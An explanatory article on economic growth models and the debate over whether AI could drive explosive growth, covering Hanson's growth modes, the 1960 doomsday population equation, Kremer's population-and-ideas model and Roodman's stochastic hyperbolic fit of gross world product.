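# Economic growth modes, brain-emulation economies and the debate over AI-driven acceleration

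## What would it mean for AI to accelerate economic growth?

Economic growth is the yearly increase in the value of what an economy produces, adjusted for inflation. Some leading AI developers expect artificial intelligence to push it far above its present pace. According to OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has spoken of 10–15% a year, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, of 30% or more. Most economists expect a few per cent. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which the median economist forecast US growth of 2.5% a year up to 2030. The median employee of an AI company gave the same forecast, though the sample included only 27 such employees.

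### Rates, levels and doubling times

Gross world product (GWP) is the value of everything the world produces in a year. It has grown by about 3% a year since 1900, according to Davidson's *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021), and Fortune (2026) put the current rate at 3.5%. Output per person in the most technically advanced countries has grown more slowly, at about 2% a year. Davidson's full study, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), attributes the difference to population growth and to poorer countries catching up.

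The size of a tenfold rise in growth depends on the measure. Ten times the world's growth rate is about 30% a year, which is Davidson's threshold for "explosive growth". Ten times the per-person rate of a rich country is nearer 20%. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (Cunningham, 2025) collects such forecasts, including a simulation by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh. In their simulation, full automation within 20 years raises growth roughly tenfold, to about 18% a year, which is still below Davidson's threshold.

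Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, tighten the definition by calling growth explosive when GWP exceeds 130% of its highest value in any earlier year. If a catastrophe cut world output from 100 to 50 and output recovered to 70 the next year, growth that year would be 40%, but the rebound would not count because 70 is still below the old peak.

A growth rate is easier to picture as a doubling time, the number of years output takes to double at that rate. At low rates, dividing 70 by the percentage gives a close estimate. The estimate is less accurate at high rates (at 100% it gives 0.7 years instead of one), so the table uses the exact formula, ln 2 / ln(1 + g), where g is the yearly growth rate as a decimal.

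| Growth per year | Doubling time | Output after ten years, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.2 |
| 5% | 14 years | 1.6 |
| 15% | 5.0 years | 4.0 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 13.8 |
| 100% | 1 year | 1,024 |

Predictions often come as a multiple and a date, which can also be converted into an annual growth rate. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows at 4.7% a year, and one that becomes ten times as large in that time grows at 16.6% a year.

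A change in the level of output differs from a change in its growth rate, but the debate often compares the two. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, contrast MIT economist Daron Acemoglu's view that AI will raise US output by less than 2% over ten years with the view that GWP could grow by more than 30% a year. Acemoglu's figure is a change in level, meaning that after ten years the economy would be less than 2% larger than it would have been without AI. That amounts to less than 0.2 percentage points of extra growth a year. The 30% is an annual growth rate, and if it held for ten years in a world that would otherwise have grown at 3% a year, output would end up about ten times as large as it would have been.

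The same future can therefore sound tame or wild, depending on which number a writer picks. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a set of scenarios for the United States (not forecasts), gives both. In the middle scenario the economy grows at twice its normal rate, and output in 2030 is 8.3% higher than it would be without AI. In the extreme scenario growth reaches 15% a year, yet output in 2030 is only 32.4% higher, since growth climbs to that pace as AI spreads and has had little time to compound. (Anthropic gives a doubling time of 4.5 years for this case; yearly compounding at 15% gives 5.0.)

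Income can also keep rising for a very long time through one gain after another without its growth rate increasing. US income per person has grown at about 2% a year since 1870, through electrification, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics, the transistor and the internet. The economist Charles Jones emphasises this record in a paper summarised in the Conversable Economist blog post *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). Each of these inventions made people richer, but it may have taken a steady supply of them to keep growth at 2%. For AI to accelerate growth, its gains would have to be larger than those of past inventions, or come faster.

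### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Growth at a constant rate is exponential, and its doubling time never changes. An economy with an output of 100 and a doubling time of 40 years reaches 200 in year 40, 400 in year 80 and 800 in year 120.

Growth is hyperbolic when the growth rate rises with output steeply enough that the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. If the growth rate is proportional to output, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. An economy that again starts at 100 and reaches 200 in year 40 would then reach 400 in year 60, 800 in year 70 and 1,600 in year 75. The intervals of 40, 20, 10, 5 years and so on never add up to more than 80, and the formula for output in year t, Y = 100 / (1 − t/80), has no finite value in year 80. Mathematicians call such a date a finite-time singularity.

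Exponential growth in output Y follows dY/dt = aY, where dY/dt is how fast Y is increasing at a given moment. Hyperbolic growth follows dY/dt = aY^c, with c greater than 1. The example above has c = 2. A value only slightly above 1 also leads to a singularity, though possibly a much later one.

Trammell and Korinek (2020) point out in *Economic growth under transformative AI* that infinite output is physically impossible, as is exponential growth that never ends. A growth model that reaches a singularity has therefore stopped describing a real economy by that point. But Trammell and Korinek take seriously the possibility that an economy could follow such a curve for a while, until land, energy or some other limit that has seldom mattered before begins to constrain it.

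### How economists model output

To say why growth might speed up, economists need an account of where output comes from. They start from a production function, a formula that turns quantities of inputs into a quantity of output. A common one is

Y = A × K^(1/3) × L^(2/3)

where K is capital (machines, buildings, computers) and L is labour. Economists call this form Cobb-Douglas. Its exponents match the shares of income that have gone to the owners of capital and to workers in rich countries, historically about one third and two thirds.

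The remaining term, A, is total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that the quantities of capital and labour do not account for. If a bakery makes 10% more bread with the same ovens and bakers because somebody found a better order in which to bake, its TFP has risen by 10%. For a whole economy, statisticians calculate TFP as a remainder. If output grows by 3%, capital by 3% and labour by 1%, then under the formula capital accounts for one percentage point of the growth, labour for two thirds of a point, and TFP for the remaining 1.3 points.

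Returns to scale describe how output responds when all inputs grow together. Returns are constant if doubling the inputs doubles the output, as when a second, identical bakery doubles the supply of bread. Trammell and Korinek apply the same reasoning to the whole planet, suggesting that doubling the earth, with all its labour and capital, would presumably double output.

Increasing one input while the others stay fixed raises output less than increasing them all together. Davidson gives the example of a fixed number of workers who receive more and more machines. Once all the workers are fully occupied, another machine adds very little. In the formula above, doubling capital alone raises output by 26%, and doubling output through capital alone requires eight times as much capital.

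Returns to scale are increasing when technology is counted as an input. The second bakery needs its own ovens and bakers, but it can use the first one's recipe, because any number of people can use an idea at once. If K, L and A all double, output in the formula quadruples.

Growth models also distinguish accumulable inputs, which people can increase by investing output, from those that are not accumulable. Machines are accumulable, since a steel mill can supply the steel for another mill. Human workers so far are not. Investing more output doesn't produce more adults, and Davidson notes that since the late nineteenth century people have had fewer children as output rose. Capital can therefore keep pace with output while labour grows at its own rate, leaving fewer available workers for each new machine. If machines could do the workers' jobs, doubling output could make it possible to double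 everything on the right-hand side of the formula except A.

AI's effect on growth depends heavily on how well machines replace workers. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which buyers increase their use of one input relative to another when its relative price falls by 1%. Left and right shoes have an elasticity of zero, because people buy them in equal numbers whatever their relative price. Trammell and Korinek use food and other goods as an example of low elasticity. When food was scarce, people spent a larger share of their income on it because other goods were poor substitutes. Factory-made and handmade goods have a high elasticity, and factory goods took a growing share of spending as they became plentiful.

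The effect on output is large. For example, an economy might start with an output of 100 and equal weight on machines and workers. Its stock of machines then grows a hundredfold while the number of workers stays the same.

| Elasticity of substitution between machines and workers | Output after machines grow a hundredfold |
|---|---|
| 0 (like left and right shoes) | 100 |
| 0.5 | 198 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 1,000 |
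| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 5,050 |

When the elasticity is below 1, the scarce input limits output. With an elasticity of 0.5, output can never pass 200, however many machines the economy builds. At exactly 1, output has no limit, but each further machine adds less than the last. Trammell and Korinek (2023) report in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a later version of their survey, that the elasticity between capital and labour today is no greater than 1. They see the central question as whether and when AI will make capital a close enough substitute for labour to drive growth on its own.

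### What "discontinuous" can mean

People who expect AI to transform the economy often call the change discontinuous, and so do their critics. The word covers three claims that can be true or false separately.

One meaning of acceleration is that the growth rate rises quickly, for example from 3% to 15% within a few years instead of over several generations. This leaves open what happens afterwards. Erdil and Besiroglu describe a case in which automating many tasks within a brief period produces a surge in growth that may well be temporary. If growth ran at 15% for five years and then returned to 3%, output would remain nearly three quarters higher than if growth had stayed at 3% throughout.

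Another claim is that growth shifts to a new constant rate and stays there. Trammell and Korinek's example is the Industrial Revolution, which raised global growth from near zero to somewhat over 2% a year. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, sees all of economic history as a sequence of such "growth modes". The shift to a new rate could take five years or a hundred.

Finally, the growth rate may keep rising with no upper limit. This can happen without a sudden jump, since the hyperbola described earlier is smooth in every year before the singularity. An ever-rising rate also need not lead to a singularity. Trammell and Korinek imagine robots that double their numbers in one year, triple them in the next, and so on. There would be 24 times as many robots after three years and about 40 million times as many after ten, but the number would be finite at every date.

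Fairly small changes to a model can move it from one of these cases to another. In the simplest model in Trammell and Korinek's later survey, machines are perfect substitutes for workers. If technology doesn't improve, growth settles at a constant rate, which depends on how much output people save and how many machines a machine can build in a year. If technology improves steadily, the growth rate rises without limit. If technology improves steadily but production also requires land, which is in fixed supply, growth under a Cobb-Douglas production function again settles at a constant rate, possibly far above today's.

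### Labour that can be copied

A brain emulation would be a computer simulation of a particular human brain, detailed enough to do that person's mental work. Economists model emulations because their owners could copy them, so labour could be accumulated in the way capital is.

Raising and training a human worker takes about two decades, whereas an owner could add emulations as fast as suppliers could build the computers to run them. Each copy would also start with the skills of the original, so modellers would not have to guess which mental tasks it could do, as they must with other kinds of AI.

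In a model that Trammell and Korinek adapt from a 2001 paper by Hanson, owners of capital can use it either as equipment or as robots that do people's work. At first they use all of it as equipment, because robots cost too much for the work they do. As capital becomes cheaper and wages rise, robots eventually become worth using, and from then on the supply of labour grows with investment. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has suggested reading those robots as emulations that were always technically possible but too expensive. The equations are the same on either reading, and would also be the same for AI software not based on any brain, as long as it could do all of a worker's job.

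## Is economic history a sequence of growth modes?

In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), Hanson expected readers to balk at the growth rates that copyable labour produces in his model. In response, he argued that the world economy had sped up enormously before, and that projecting that record forward pointed to another jump of similar size.

The projection comes from a separate paper, Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), which divided the human past into a few long periods, each with its own constant growth rate. According to Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the human trajectory*, Hanson was the first to study economic output, rather than population, over such a long stretch. He kept revising the paper until at least December 2000, and its forecasts changed. The data, tables and calculations below come from the May 2000 version.

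### Two million years in 54 data points

Nobody measured world output before modern times, so the early figures are inferred from population. Hanson took most of his series from the economic historian Brad De Long, who had combined output estimates for modern times with population estimates for much earlier periods. To estimate output from population, De Long assumed a linear relation between the population growth rate and output per person. The idea is that people close to subsistence raise more children when they are slightly better off. Hanson notes that the relation seems valid only at low incomes.

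De Long had taken his three population figures for the time before 10,000 BC from a 1960 article. Hanson replaced them with two newer estimates, of about 10,000 people in 2 million BC and half a million in roughly 750,000 BC. The finished series has 54 points.

Those two early population estimates, both rough guesses, largely determine the growth rate for the hunting era, the longest period in the human record. A fifty-fold rise over 1.25 million years is 5.6 doublings, or one about every 220,000 years. Hanson's two fits give similar doubling times of 230,000 and 224,000 years.

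Hanson also added a period before humans existed. Fossils suggest that, starting 550 million years ago, the largest animal brains doubled in size about every 34 million years. He warns that this is not obviously growth in output, but he later uses it as an extra case.

### Four exponentials or three

Hanson's simpler model adds up several terms, each of which grows at its own constant rate. A fast-growing term starts out too small to matter and eventually overtakes the rest. Suppose an old sector with an output of 1,000 doubles every 1,000 years, and a new sector with an output of 1 doubles every 50 years. Total output at first grows by 0.07% a year. After 500 years, the new sector has nearly caught up and the total grows by about 0.6% a year. After 1,000 years, the new sector is almost the whole economy and growth is about 1.4% a year.

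Four such terms fit the series with an average error of 1.8%. In the table, a "halving" means the doubling time fell by half, so 7.2 halvings make growth about 150 times faster.

| Mode | Doubling time | Largest term from | Halvings of the doubling time since the previous mode | Doublings of output during the mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain size | 34 million years | 550 million BC | – | about 16 |
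| Hunters | 230,000 years | 2 million BC | 7.2 | 8.7 |
| Farmers | 860 years | 4700 BC | 8.1 | 7.5 |
| (unnamed) | 58 years | 1730 | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 1.9 | more than 6.3 |

Hanson could not identify the mode with the 58-year doubling time. It seemed to be needed only because the change from farming to industry was slower than a simple sum of two exponential terms allows. Leaving it out made the fit visibly worse.

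He therefore tried another way of joining the terms, which lets a transition be fast or slow. It uses the constant-elasticity form that economists use for production functions. If x is the old mode's term and y the new one's, combined output is

C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

When the power a is 1, the terms are simply added. When a is very large, the economy switches at once to whichever term is bigger, and as a approaches zero, the transition becomes endlessly slow. Three terms combined this way fit the data with an average error of 1.7%.

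| Mode | Doubling time | Becomes dominant | Halvings of the doubling time since the previous mode | Doublings of output during the mode | Power a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunters | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 7.3 | 8.9 | – |
| Farmers | 909 years | 4856 BC | 7.9 | 7.6 | 2.4 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | 7.2 | more than 9.2 | 0.094 |

Both models have eight parameters. The sum has a size and a growth rate for each of its four terms, while the constant-elasticity version has a size and a growth rate for each of three terms, plus two powers. Hanson preferred the constant-elasticity version, though its total squared error was only 8.5% smaller than the sum's.

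The powers describe how the old and new ways of producing affected each other. If each term is 100, a plain sum gives 200. A power of 2.4 gives only 133, so the two modes interfere with each other. Hanson finds this plausible for hunting and farming, which competed for the same land and labour. A power of 0.094 gives roughly 160,000, so each mode makes the other far more productive. Hanson attributes this to better farming, which freed workers for industry, and to industrial technology, which improved the farms.

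The powers also determine how quickly growth shifts from one mode to the next. Growth in this model is a weighted average of the two modes' rates, and the newer mode's weight rises along an S-shaped curve. Farming's weight takes about 2,400 years to go from 10% to 90%, which is less than three of farming's doubling times. Industry's takes about 430 years, or nearly 70 of industry's doubling times.

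### An industrial mode that arrives in 2020

The date in the last row of that table looks like a mistake. If industry became dominant only in 2020, most of the factories and power stations of the twentieth century belonged to the "old" mode. Hanson accepts that this rules out a literal reading of the labels "farming" and "industry". (The 160,000 in the example above points the same way, since no two real sectors combine like that.)

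Hanson looked instead for something that had grown at the new pace long before the economy did. One candidate was the number of scientific journals, which had doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output still took around a century to double. The number of American engineers had doubled every 10 years, and the number of important discoveries every 20. He proposed, "though only weakly", that the new mode was the spread of knowledge through networks of specialists, in place of the older spread of seeds and tools.

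The 2020 date implies that the world is in the middle of a long acceleration that does not depend on AI. This can be checked, because Hanson's parameters imply growth of about 1.1% a year in 1800, 2.6% in 1900, 5.1% in 2000 and 8.0% in 2100.

World growth hasn't followed that path. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, notes that GWP doubled between 2000 and 2019. Over the same years, the constant-elasticity model implies growth by a factor of about 2.7, and the sum of exponentials about 2.4. For 2026, the constant-elasticity model gives 5.9% growth, against the 3.5% that Fortune reported. Two decades is a short period next to two million years, so the slower growth might be noise. But these are the only years of data that Hanson didn't have when he chose his curves, and growth fell short of both models, especially the constant-elasticity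 model, which he preferred.

Hanson tested both models by refitting them to the data up to 1900 and forecasting the next century. World output grew by a factor of 37 in that time. The sum of exponentials predicted 35, which is impressive because the industrial term became the largest only in 1903 in the full fit. The constant-elasticity model predicted 22. Its doubling time for industry was nearly unchanged (6.4 years instead of 6.3), but its estimated date for the transition was around 2060. He concluded that his method estimated growth rates better than dates.

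### From past jumps to the next one

To forecast the next growth mode, Hanson assumed that it would outpace its predecessor by a factor similar to those of past modes. He treated the past speed-ups as random draws from one unchanging distribution, and the next speed-up as another draw from it.

In the constant-elasticity model the past draws are 7.3, 7.9 and 7.2 halvings of the doubling time. Applied to industry's 6.3 years, they give:

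- 2.1 weeks, if the next jump is like the one from growing brains to hunting
- 1.3 weeks, if it is like the one from hunting to farming
- 2.3 weeks, if it is like the one from farming to industry

An economy that doubled every 2.3 weeks would grow nearly seven-million-fold in a year. The sum-of-exponentials model gives a much wider range of doubling times because its last two jumps were small. Starting from a doubling time of 15 years, its four draws give new doubling times of 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 4 years.

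To estimate when the industrial mode would end, Hanson made a similar assumption about how many times output doubles before a mode ends. The sum-of-exponentials model gave dates of 1963, 2032 or 2066, or 2162 if the mode lasted as many doublings as the growth of brains. The constant-elasticity model gave 1976 and 1996 based on the two economic modes, and 2072 based on the growth of brains. Counting doublings of only the dominant term, instead of total output, changed those constant-elasticity dates to 2067, 2075 and 2120.

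Hanson sketched how such a transition might look with a doubling time of 2.3 weeks and the same power as the industrial transition. In the first noticeable year, set at 2041 for illustration, the growth rate would be 6% higher than before (3.18% instead of 3%, say). By 2047 the economy would have grown by a larger factor than in the two million years up to 2040. Even a "slow" new mode, doubling every two years, would be over in forty years if it lasted for twenty doublings. He thought growth would very likely reach fundamental physical limits within a few decades at most.

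Hanson's forecast was tentative, and the doubling time for the new mode changed between versions. In June 1998, Hanson announced an early version in a mailing-list message, *Long-Run Growth Trends*, with a doubling time of between one month and four years. The 2001 paper on machine intelligence cites a 1998 version for a median forecast of one to two years. The abstract of December 2000, in which Hanson wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode, gives a doubling time of days.

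| Version | Next doubling time | When |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement, June 1998 | One month to four years | Within about 50 years |
| 1998 version, as cited in the 2001 paper | One to two years (median) | Around 2025 |
| May 2000, sum of exponentials | 0.05 to 4 years | 1963, 2032, 2066 or 2162 |
| May 2000, constant elasticity | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks | 1976, 1996 or 2072; by the other count, 2067, 2075 or 2120 |
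| Abstract, December 2000 | Days | Within the next century |

The move from weeks to days is small, since 1.3 weeks is nine days. The drop from years to weeks is much larger, and within the May 2000 text it comes from choosing between two curves whose average errors differ by a tenth of a percentage point. Both curves must fit the gradual speed-up between about 1730 and 1903. If that speed-up was a separate growth mode, history contains small jumps, and the next doubling time could be as long as four years. If it was part of one slow transition, every jump on record was enormous.

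Hanson also made an argument that did not use growth modes. Four days before the June 1998 announcement, he analysed the supply of and demand for investment capital in *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson 1998). He concluded that a single new technology was unlikely to bring very fast growth quickly, because other inputs would hold it back. For example, training workers takes time however cheap computers become. He thought all new technologies combined might bring fast growth in about a century and a half. The forecasts in the two pieces were about a century apart.

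### The dates that have passed

Three of the dates in Hanson's May 2000 text had already passed when he wrote it, though he offered them as a range of samples, not as predictions. They show that the industrial mode had already lasted for more doublings of output than some earlier modes. By Hanson's count, it had produced more than 9.2 doublings in the constant-elasticity model, compared with 8.9 for hunting and 7.6 for farming. This could mean that the next mode is overdue, or that modes don't last for a regular number of doublings.

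The 2025 date is a fairer test, because Hanson gave it in advance as a median. A doubling time of one to two years means annual growth of 41% to 100%, whereas world output now grows at 3.5% and takes about 20 years to double. A median leaves half of the probability for later dates, so one missed median doesn't refute the method, and Hanson attached "large uncertainties" to it. But the miss does count against the method's timing, which he had already called its weaker part.

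The forecast that a new growth mode might appear within a century of 2000 is still unresolved and will be hard to disprove for a long time.

### How much can two jumps support?

Hanson remarked on how precise the range of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks was. The range is narrow because it is based on only a few cases, which happen to lie close together. Only two of the jumps, from hunting to farming and from farming to industry, are changes in the growth of human output.

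Two past jumps in the growth rate are too few to predict the next one precisely. If the sizes of the jumps, measured in halvings of the doubling time, follow a bell curve, the 90% prediction interval for a third runs from about 4 to 11 halvings, which would give a new doubling time of anywhere from about a day to six months. Adding the jump from brains to hunting narrows this range to between five days and a month, so the fossil brain data account for much of the apparent precision. Using the four jumps in the sum of exponentials makes the interval wide enough to include no speed-up at all.

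The intervals also leave out uncertainty about the size of the past jumps. If the hunting population had grown by the same amount in a tenth of the time, its doubling time would have been about 22,000 years, and growth under farming would have been 25 times faster than under hunting instead of nearly 250 times. A 25-fold jump from industry's doubling time of 6.3 years would give a new doubling time of three months.

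It isn't clear that there were exactly two jumps. In *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Ben Garfinkel gathered radiocarbon evidence that the agricultural revolution brought separate accelerations in different regions. He called Hanson's series of three exponentials the neatest alternative to continuous acceleration, but thought it more likely that growth in each era was irregular, with a rough upper limit on its speed. If so, a single growth rate for "farming" is an average over very different histories, and the ratio between two such averages is little help in predicting the next one.

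Roodman, commenting on Garfinkel's paper, objected to the way in which Hanson and most others in the field had judged their fits. A curve plus an unexplained error term can match any data, he pointed out, and that would be true even of a curve shaped like the Manhattan skyline. To compare two curves one has to state how the errors should behave if a curve is right. Usually that means they should be independent, with no long runs above or below the line. Hanson's errors don't look independent. He reported that most of them came from swings lasting 500 to 1,500 years, which his models left out. The average errors of 1.8% and 1.7% therefore can't settle which of his models is better, or whether either beats a smoothly accelerating curve. (Hanson's best hyperbola had an average error of 10%, but it also had fewer adjustable numbers.)

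In the same discussion, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that a model with more adjustable parameters can be wrong in more ways, so any one setting of them starts out less probable. Hanson's best three exponentials therefore have to fit much better than a simpler curve to end up equally probable. Christiano accepted that there was reason to expect a sudden change when farming began. Total food is the food people find plus the food they produce, and if the food they produce grows faster, overall growth will jump once produced food becomes a large share of the total. He knew of no comparably simple account of the Industrial Revolution.

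The equations are also implausible if taken literally. Roodman observes that they imply every later growth mode already existed among our ape-like ancestors two million years ago, growing unnoticed until it was large enough to measure. With a doubling time of 15 years, the industrial term in 4700 BC would have been its 1903 value divided by a number 133 digits long, far less than the output of one person. Hanson would presumably reply with his explanation for why faster modes didn't start sooner, which is that a new mode may be impossible until the economy reaches some minimum size, density or level of technology. That is reasonable, but the fitted curves don't include the cause of the jumps, so they can't show whether the world is close to another threshold, or whether there is one.

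The scheme still produces the infinities of hyperbolic growth if the jumps never stop. Suppose each new mode lasts for eight doublings and is 150 times faster than the one before. A mode that doubled output every 2.3 weeks would last about 18 weeks. The next would have a doubling time of 2.6 hours, and it and the infinitely many modes after it would all fit into a single day. Roodman also concludes that an endless sequence of exponentials leads back to a singularity. Hanson thought it unreasonable to expect an infinite series of faster modes, and asked only whether there might be one more.

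Roodman considers it quite plausible that growth accelerates in episodes, and he also puts significant weight on the possibility that all of the episodes are already over. He built a statistical model of smooth acceleration with random shocks, partly to find out whether the apparent jumps could be noise, and he reports that within that model they could not. When he fitted it to the data from 10,000 BC to 1700, it gave only about a one-in-ten chance of output as high as the actual figure for 1820. That result is mildly surprising but does not refute smooth growth.

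## Or has growth accelerated continuously?

The main alternative to a sequence of growth modes is a single curve of continuously accelerating growth. On this view, growth speeds up because a larger economy or population grows faster than a smaller one, and the agricultural and industrial revolutions are only small deviations from the curve. The idea started with population, for which there are more early estimates than for output.

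### The doomsday equation

In 1960 the journal *Science* published a formula for world population by three electrical engineers at the University of Illinois, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot. They reasoned that most animals compete harder as their numbers rise, which slows their growth. People can communicate and join forces, so for them larger numbers might mean faster growth. Their equation is that of hyperbolic growth, with the power written as 1 + B:

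dy/dt = s × y^(1+B)

where y is population and s and B are constants. The growth rate is s × y^B, so if B is 1 it doubles whenever the population does. For a population that starts at y₀, the solution is

y = (y₀^(−B) − s × B × t)^(−1/B)

When B is positive, the expression in brackets shrinks over time and reaches zero at t = y₀^(−B) / (s × B), at which point y becomes infinite.

The engineers fitted the curve to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. B came out very close to 1, so population is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left until the singularity. The fit put the singularity on Friday 13 November 2026, give or take five and a half years. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, presumes that the engineers were joking about the date. His paper also gives the actual population up to 1990.

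| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | about 6.1 |
| Start of 2026 | 205 | just over 8 |

For over thirty years there were more people than the formula predicted. In 1987 the systems theorist Stuart Umpleby published a follow-up in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". According to Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, population was still ahead in 1994, halfway to doomsday. *End of the world in 2026?* estimates that the formula's prediction overtook the actual population around 2000. For early October 2026, five weeks before the doomsday date, the formula predicted 1.7 trillion people.

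The departure from hyperbolic growth began long before 2000. The population growth rate stopped rising in the 1960s, at about 2% a year, but the total was far enough above the hyperbola to stay above it for another three decades. Comparing only levels with a hyperbola can therefore miss a change in the growth rate for a long time.

### More people, more ideas

The engineers had little economic theory behind their curve. Kremer supplied some by combining two older ideas. One is Thomas Malthus's idea that population grows until it has used up the extra output that better technology allows. The other is that more people means more inventors, and that everybody can use each invention.

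His simplest model starts with a production function for people and land:

Y = A × p^α × T^(1−α)

Here A is technology, p is population, and T is land, which is fixed. As population grows, each person has less land and income per person falls. Population settles where income is just high enough for people to replace themselves. If α is two thirds, technology that is 1% better can support 3% more people at that income.

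Kremer then assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something, whatever the size of the population. Twice as many people make twice as many inventions, so technology grows at a rate of g × p, where g is the research productivity of one person. Population grows three times as fast as technology, at 3 × g × p. Population's growth rate is therefore proportional to its size, which is the engineers' equation with B equal to 1.

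Growth still accelerates under weaker assumptions. If each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage, population growth still rises with population, but only in proportion to its two-thirds power. Kremer's full model, however, does not end in a singularity. Births take time to respond to better technology, so income gradually rises. Above a certain income, people start to have fewer children, which breaks the feedback loop in which more people produce more ideas and more ideas support more people.

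Kremer tested the model on estimates of world population going back a million years. He found that the population grew by about 0.52% a year for each billion people alive. Growth averaged less than 0.00073% a year from 200,000 BC to 10,000 BC, 0.037% from then until AD 1, and 0.073% from AD 1 to 1600.

The fitted line matches the farming era poorly, even though the overall pattern looks like steady acceleration. Kremer's table puts the population at 4 million in 10,000 BC and 170 million in AD 1. At the fitted rate, that growth would have taken about 47,000 years, but it took 10,000. Growth from 170 million to the 545 million of 1600 would have taken less than 800 years, but it took about 1,600. Kremer suggests that the settlement of new land and biological evolution may have raised growth in early history.

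His other test avoids most of these figures. Around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the seas and separated several groups of people for thousands of years. If people produce ideas, the regions with the most land, and so the most people, should have advanced fastest.

| Region | Land (million km²) | Population around 1500 | People per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 million | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 14 million | 0.36 |
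| Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 1,200 to 5,000 | 0.018 to 0.074 |
| Flinders Island | under 0.01 | 0 | 0 |

By 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology. The Americas had farming, cities and elaborate calendars, while mainland Australians were hunter-gatherers. The Tasmanians lacked the boomerang and the spear-thrower, and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The last people on Flinders Island, a small island near Tasmania, died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Kremer calculates a 1 in 24 chance that the four inhabited regions would have ended up in this order at random, or 1 in 120 if Flinders Island counts as a fifth.

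The losses on Tasmania suggest that a population may need to be large just to keep the skills it has. Per Square Mile's *100,000 Years of Dramatic Population Changes* (2012) quotes an account of a 2004 model by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who concluded that the island's population had at some point fallen too low to pass complex skills on to the next generation.

The ranking seems to be weak evidence, since it has only four or five cases. Other advantages of a large landmass, such as a wider choice of plants and animals to domesticate, would produce the same order. The model also fits the densities less well than their order. To get the Old World's density right, Kremer needs a link between population and growth more than six times as strong as the one in his world data. Even then, the model gives the Americas 0.056 people per square kilometre, about a sixth of the estimate.

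### Roodman's model of growth with shocks

Kremer worked mainly with population. David Roodman, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, applied the same equation to GWP. His paper is dated June 2020, though it appeared on a preprint server only in May 2026, and its data end in 2019. He added two terms to the equation:

dY = (s × Y^(1+B) + δ × Y) dt + σ × √(Y × Y^(1+B)) dW

The first term is output that people reinvest. The second, with a negative δ, is depreciation. The last adds a random change, dW, at every instant, with a size that depends on σ and on the size of the economy.

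Earlier researchers mostly fitted a smooth curve and treated the gap between the curve and each data point as error. But the effects of a real shock carry forward. If an epidemic delays the invention of the wheel by a thousand years, the economy is smaller for those years, and because it is smaller, it also grows more slowly. Building shocks into the growth process captures this effect, gives a range of possible outputs for every date, and allows for histories in which growth never explodes. When Roodman tried both methods on simulated histories, the estimates of B had a standard deviation of 0.05 with his method and 0.14 with Kremer's.

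He chose this form for the random term because it makes the equation solvable, and he warns that it may not match how random history has been.

In his preferred fit, to data from 10,000 BC onwards, B is 0.55 with a standard error of 0.05. Each doubling of GWP therefore raises its growth rate by almost half. The median year in which output becomes infinite is 2047, with a standard error of eight years. Other choices of data give other dates:

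| Series | B | Median year of explosion |
|---|---|---|
| GWP from 10,000 BC (preferred) | 0.55 | 2047 |
| GWP from 1 million BC | 0.63 | 2041 |
| GWP from 1 million BC, with yearly figures after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
| Population from 10,000 BC | about 0.5 | 2175 |
| GWP per person from 10,000 BC | 1.70 | before 6600 BC |

The last row is absurd. Roodman notes that his equation is a worse fit for income per person, which barely moved for millennia and then rose suddenly.

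Starting from the GWP of 2019, the preferred fit gives a probability of about 10^−69 that growth never explodes. In the model, reinvestment at today's output exceeds depreciation by so much that only an extremely unlikely run of bad shocks could reverse growth. The 10^−69 figure holds only if the equation and its constants are right. Starting from the tiny economy of 1 million BC, Roodman's fit to the longer series gives a 98% probability of no explosion.

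Roodman doesn't expect infinite output, and takes the singularity as a sign that the model leaves out something that will start to matter. He names three candidates: investment and invention happen in steps rather than instantaneously, people would change how much they save and invest if growth became extreme, and production uses up natural resources. When he added resource depletion to a simulated economy, output shot up as before, then fell to zero as the resources ran out. He concludes that the world economy may be less stable, both upward and downward, than two centuries of steady growth suggest.

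He also argues from theory that constant growth almost never occurs if output feeds back into every input. Standard growth models produce constant growth because economists assume that some input, such as population or technology, grows at a constant rate regardless of output. On this view, the steady growth of the last 200 years is puzzling. In the United States, population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, yet income per person kept growing at about the same pace.

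### How much of the curve is in the data?

Ben Garfinkel examined the evidence behind such curves in *Does economic history point toward a singularity* (2020) and found very little support for a hyperbola before the Industrial Revolution. He traced Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in a much older book.

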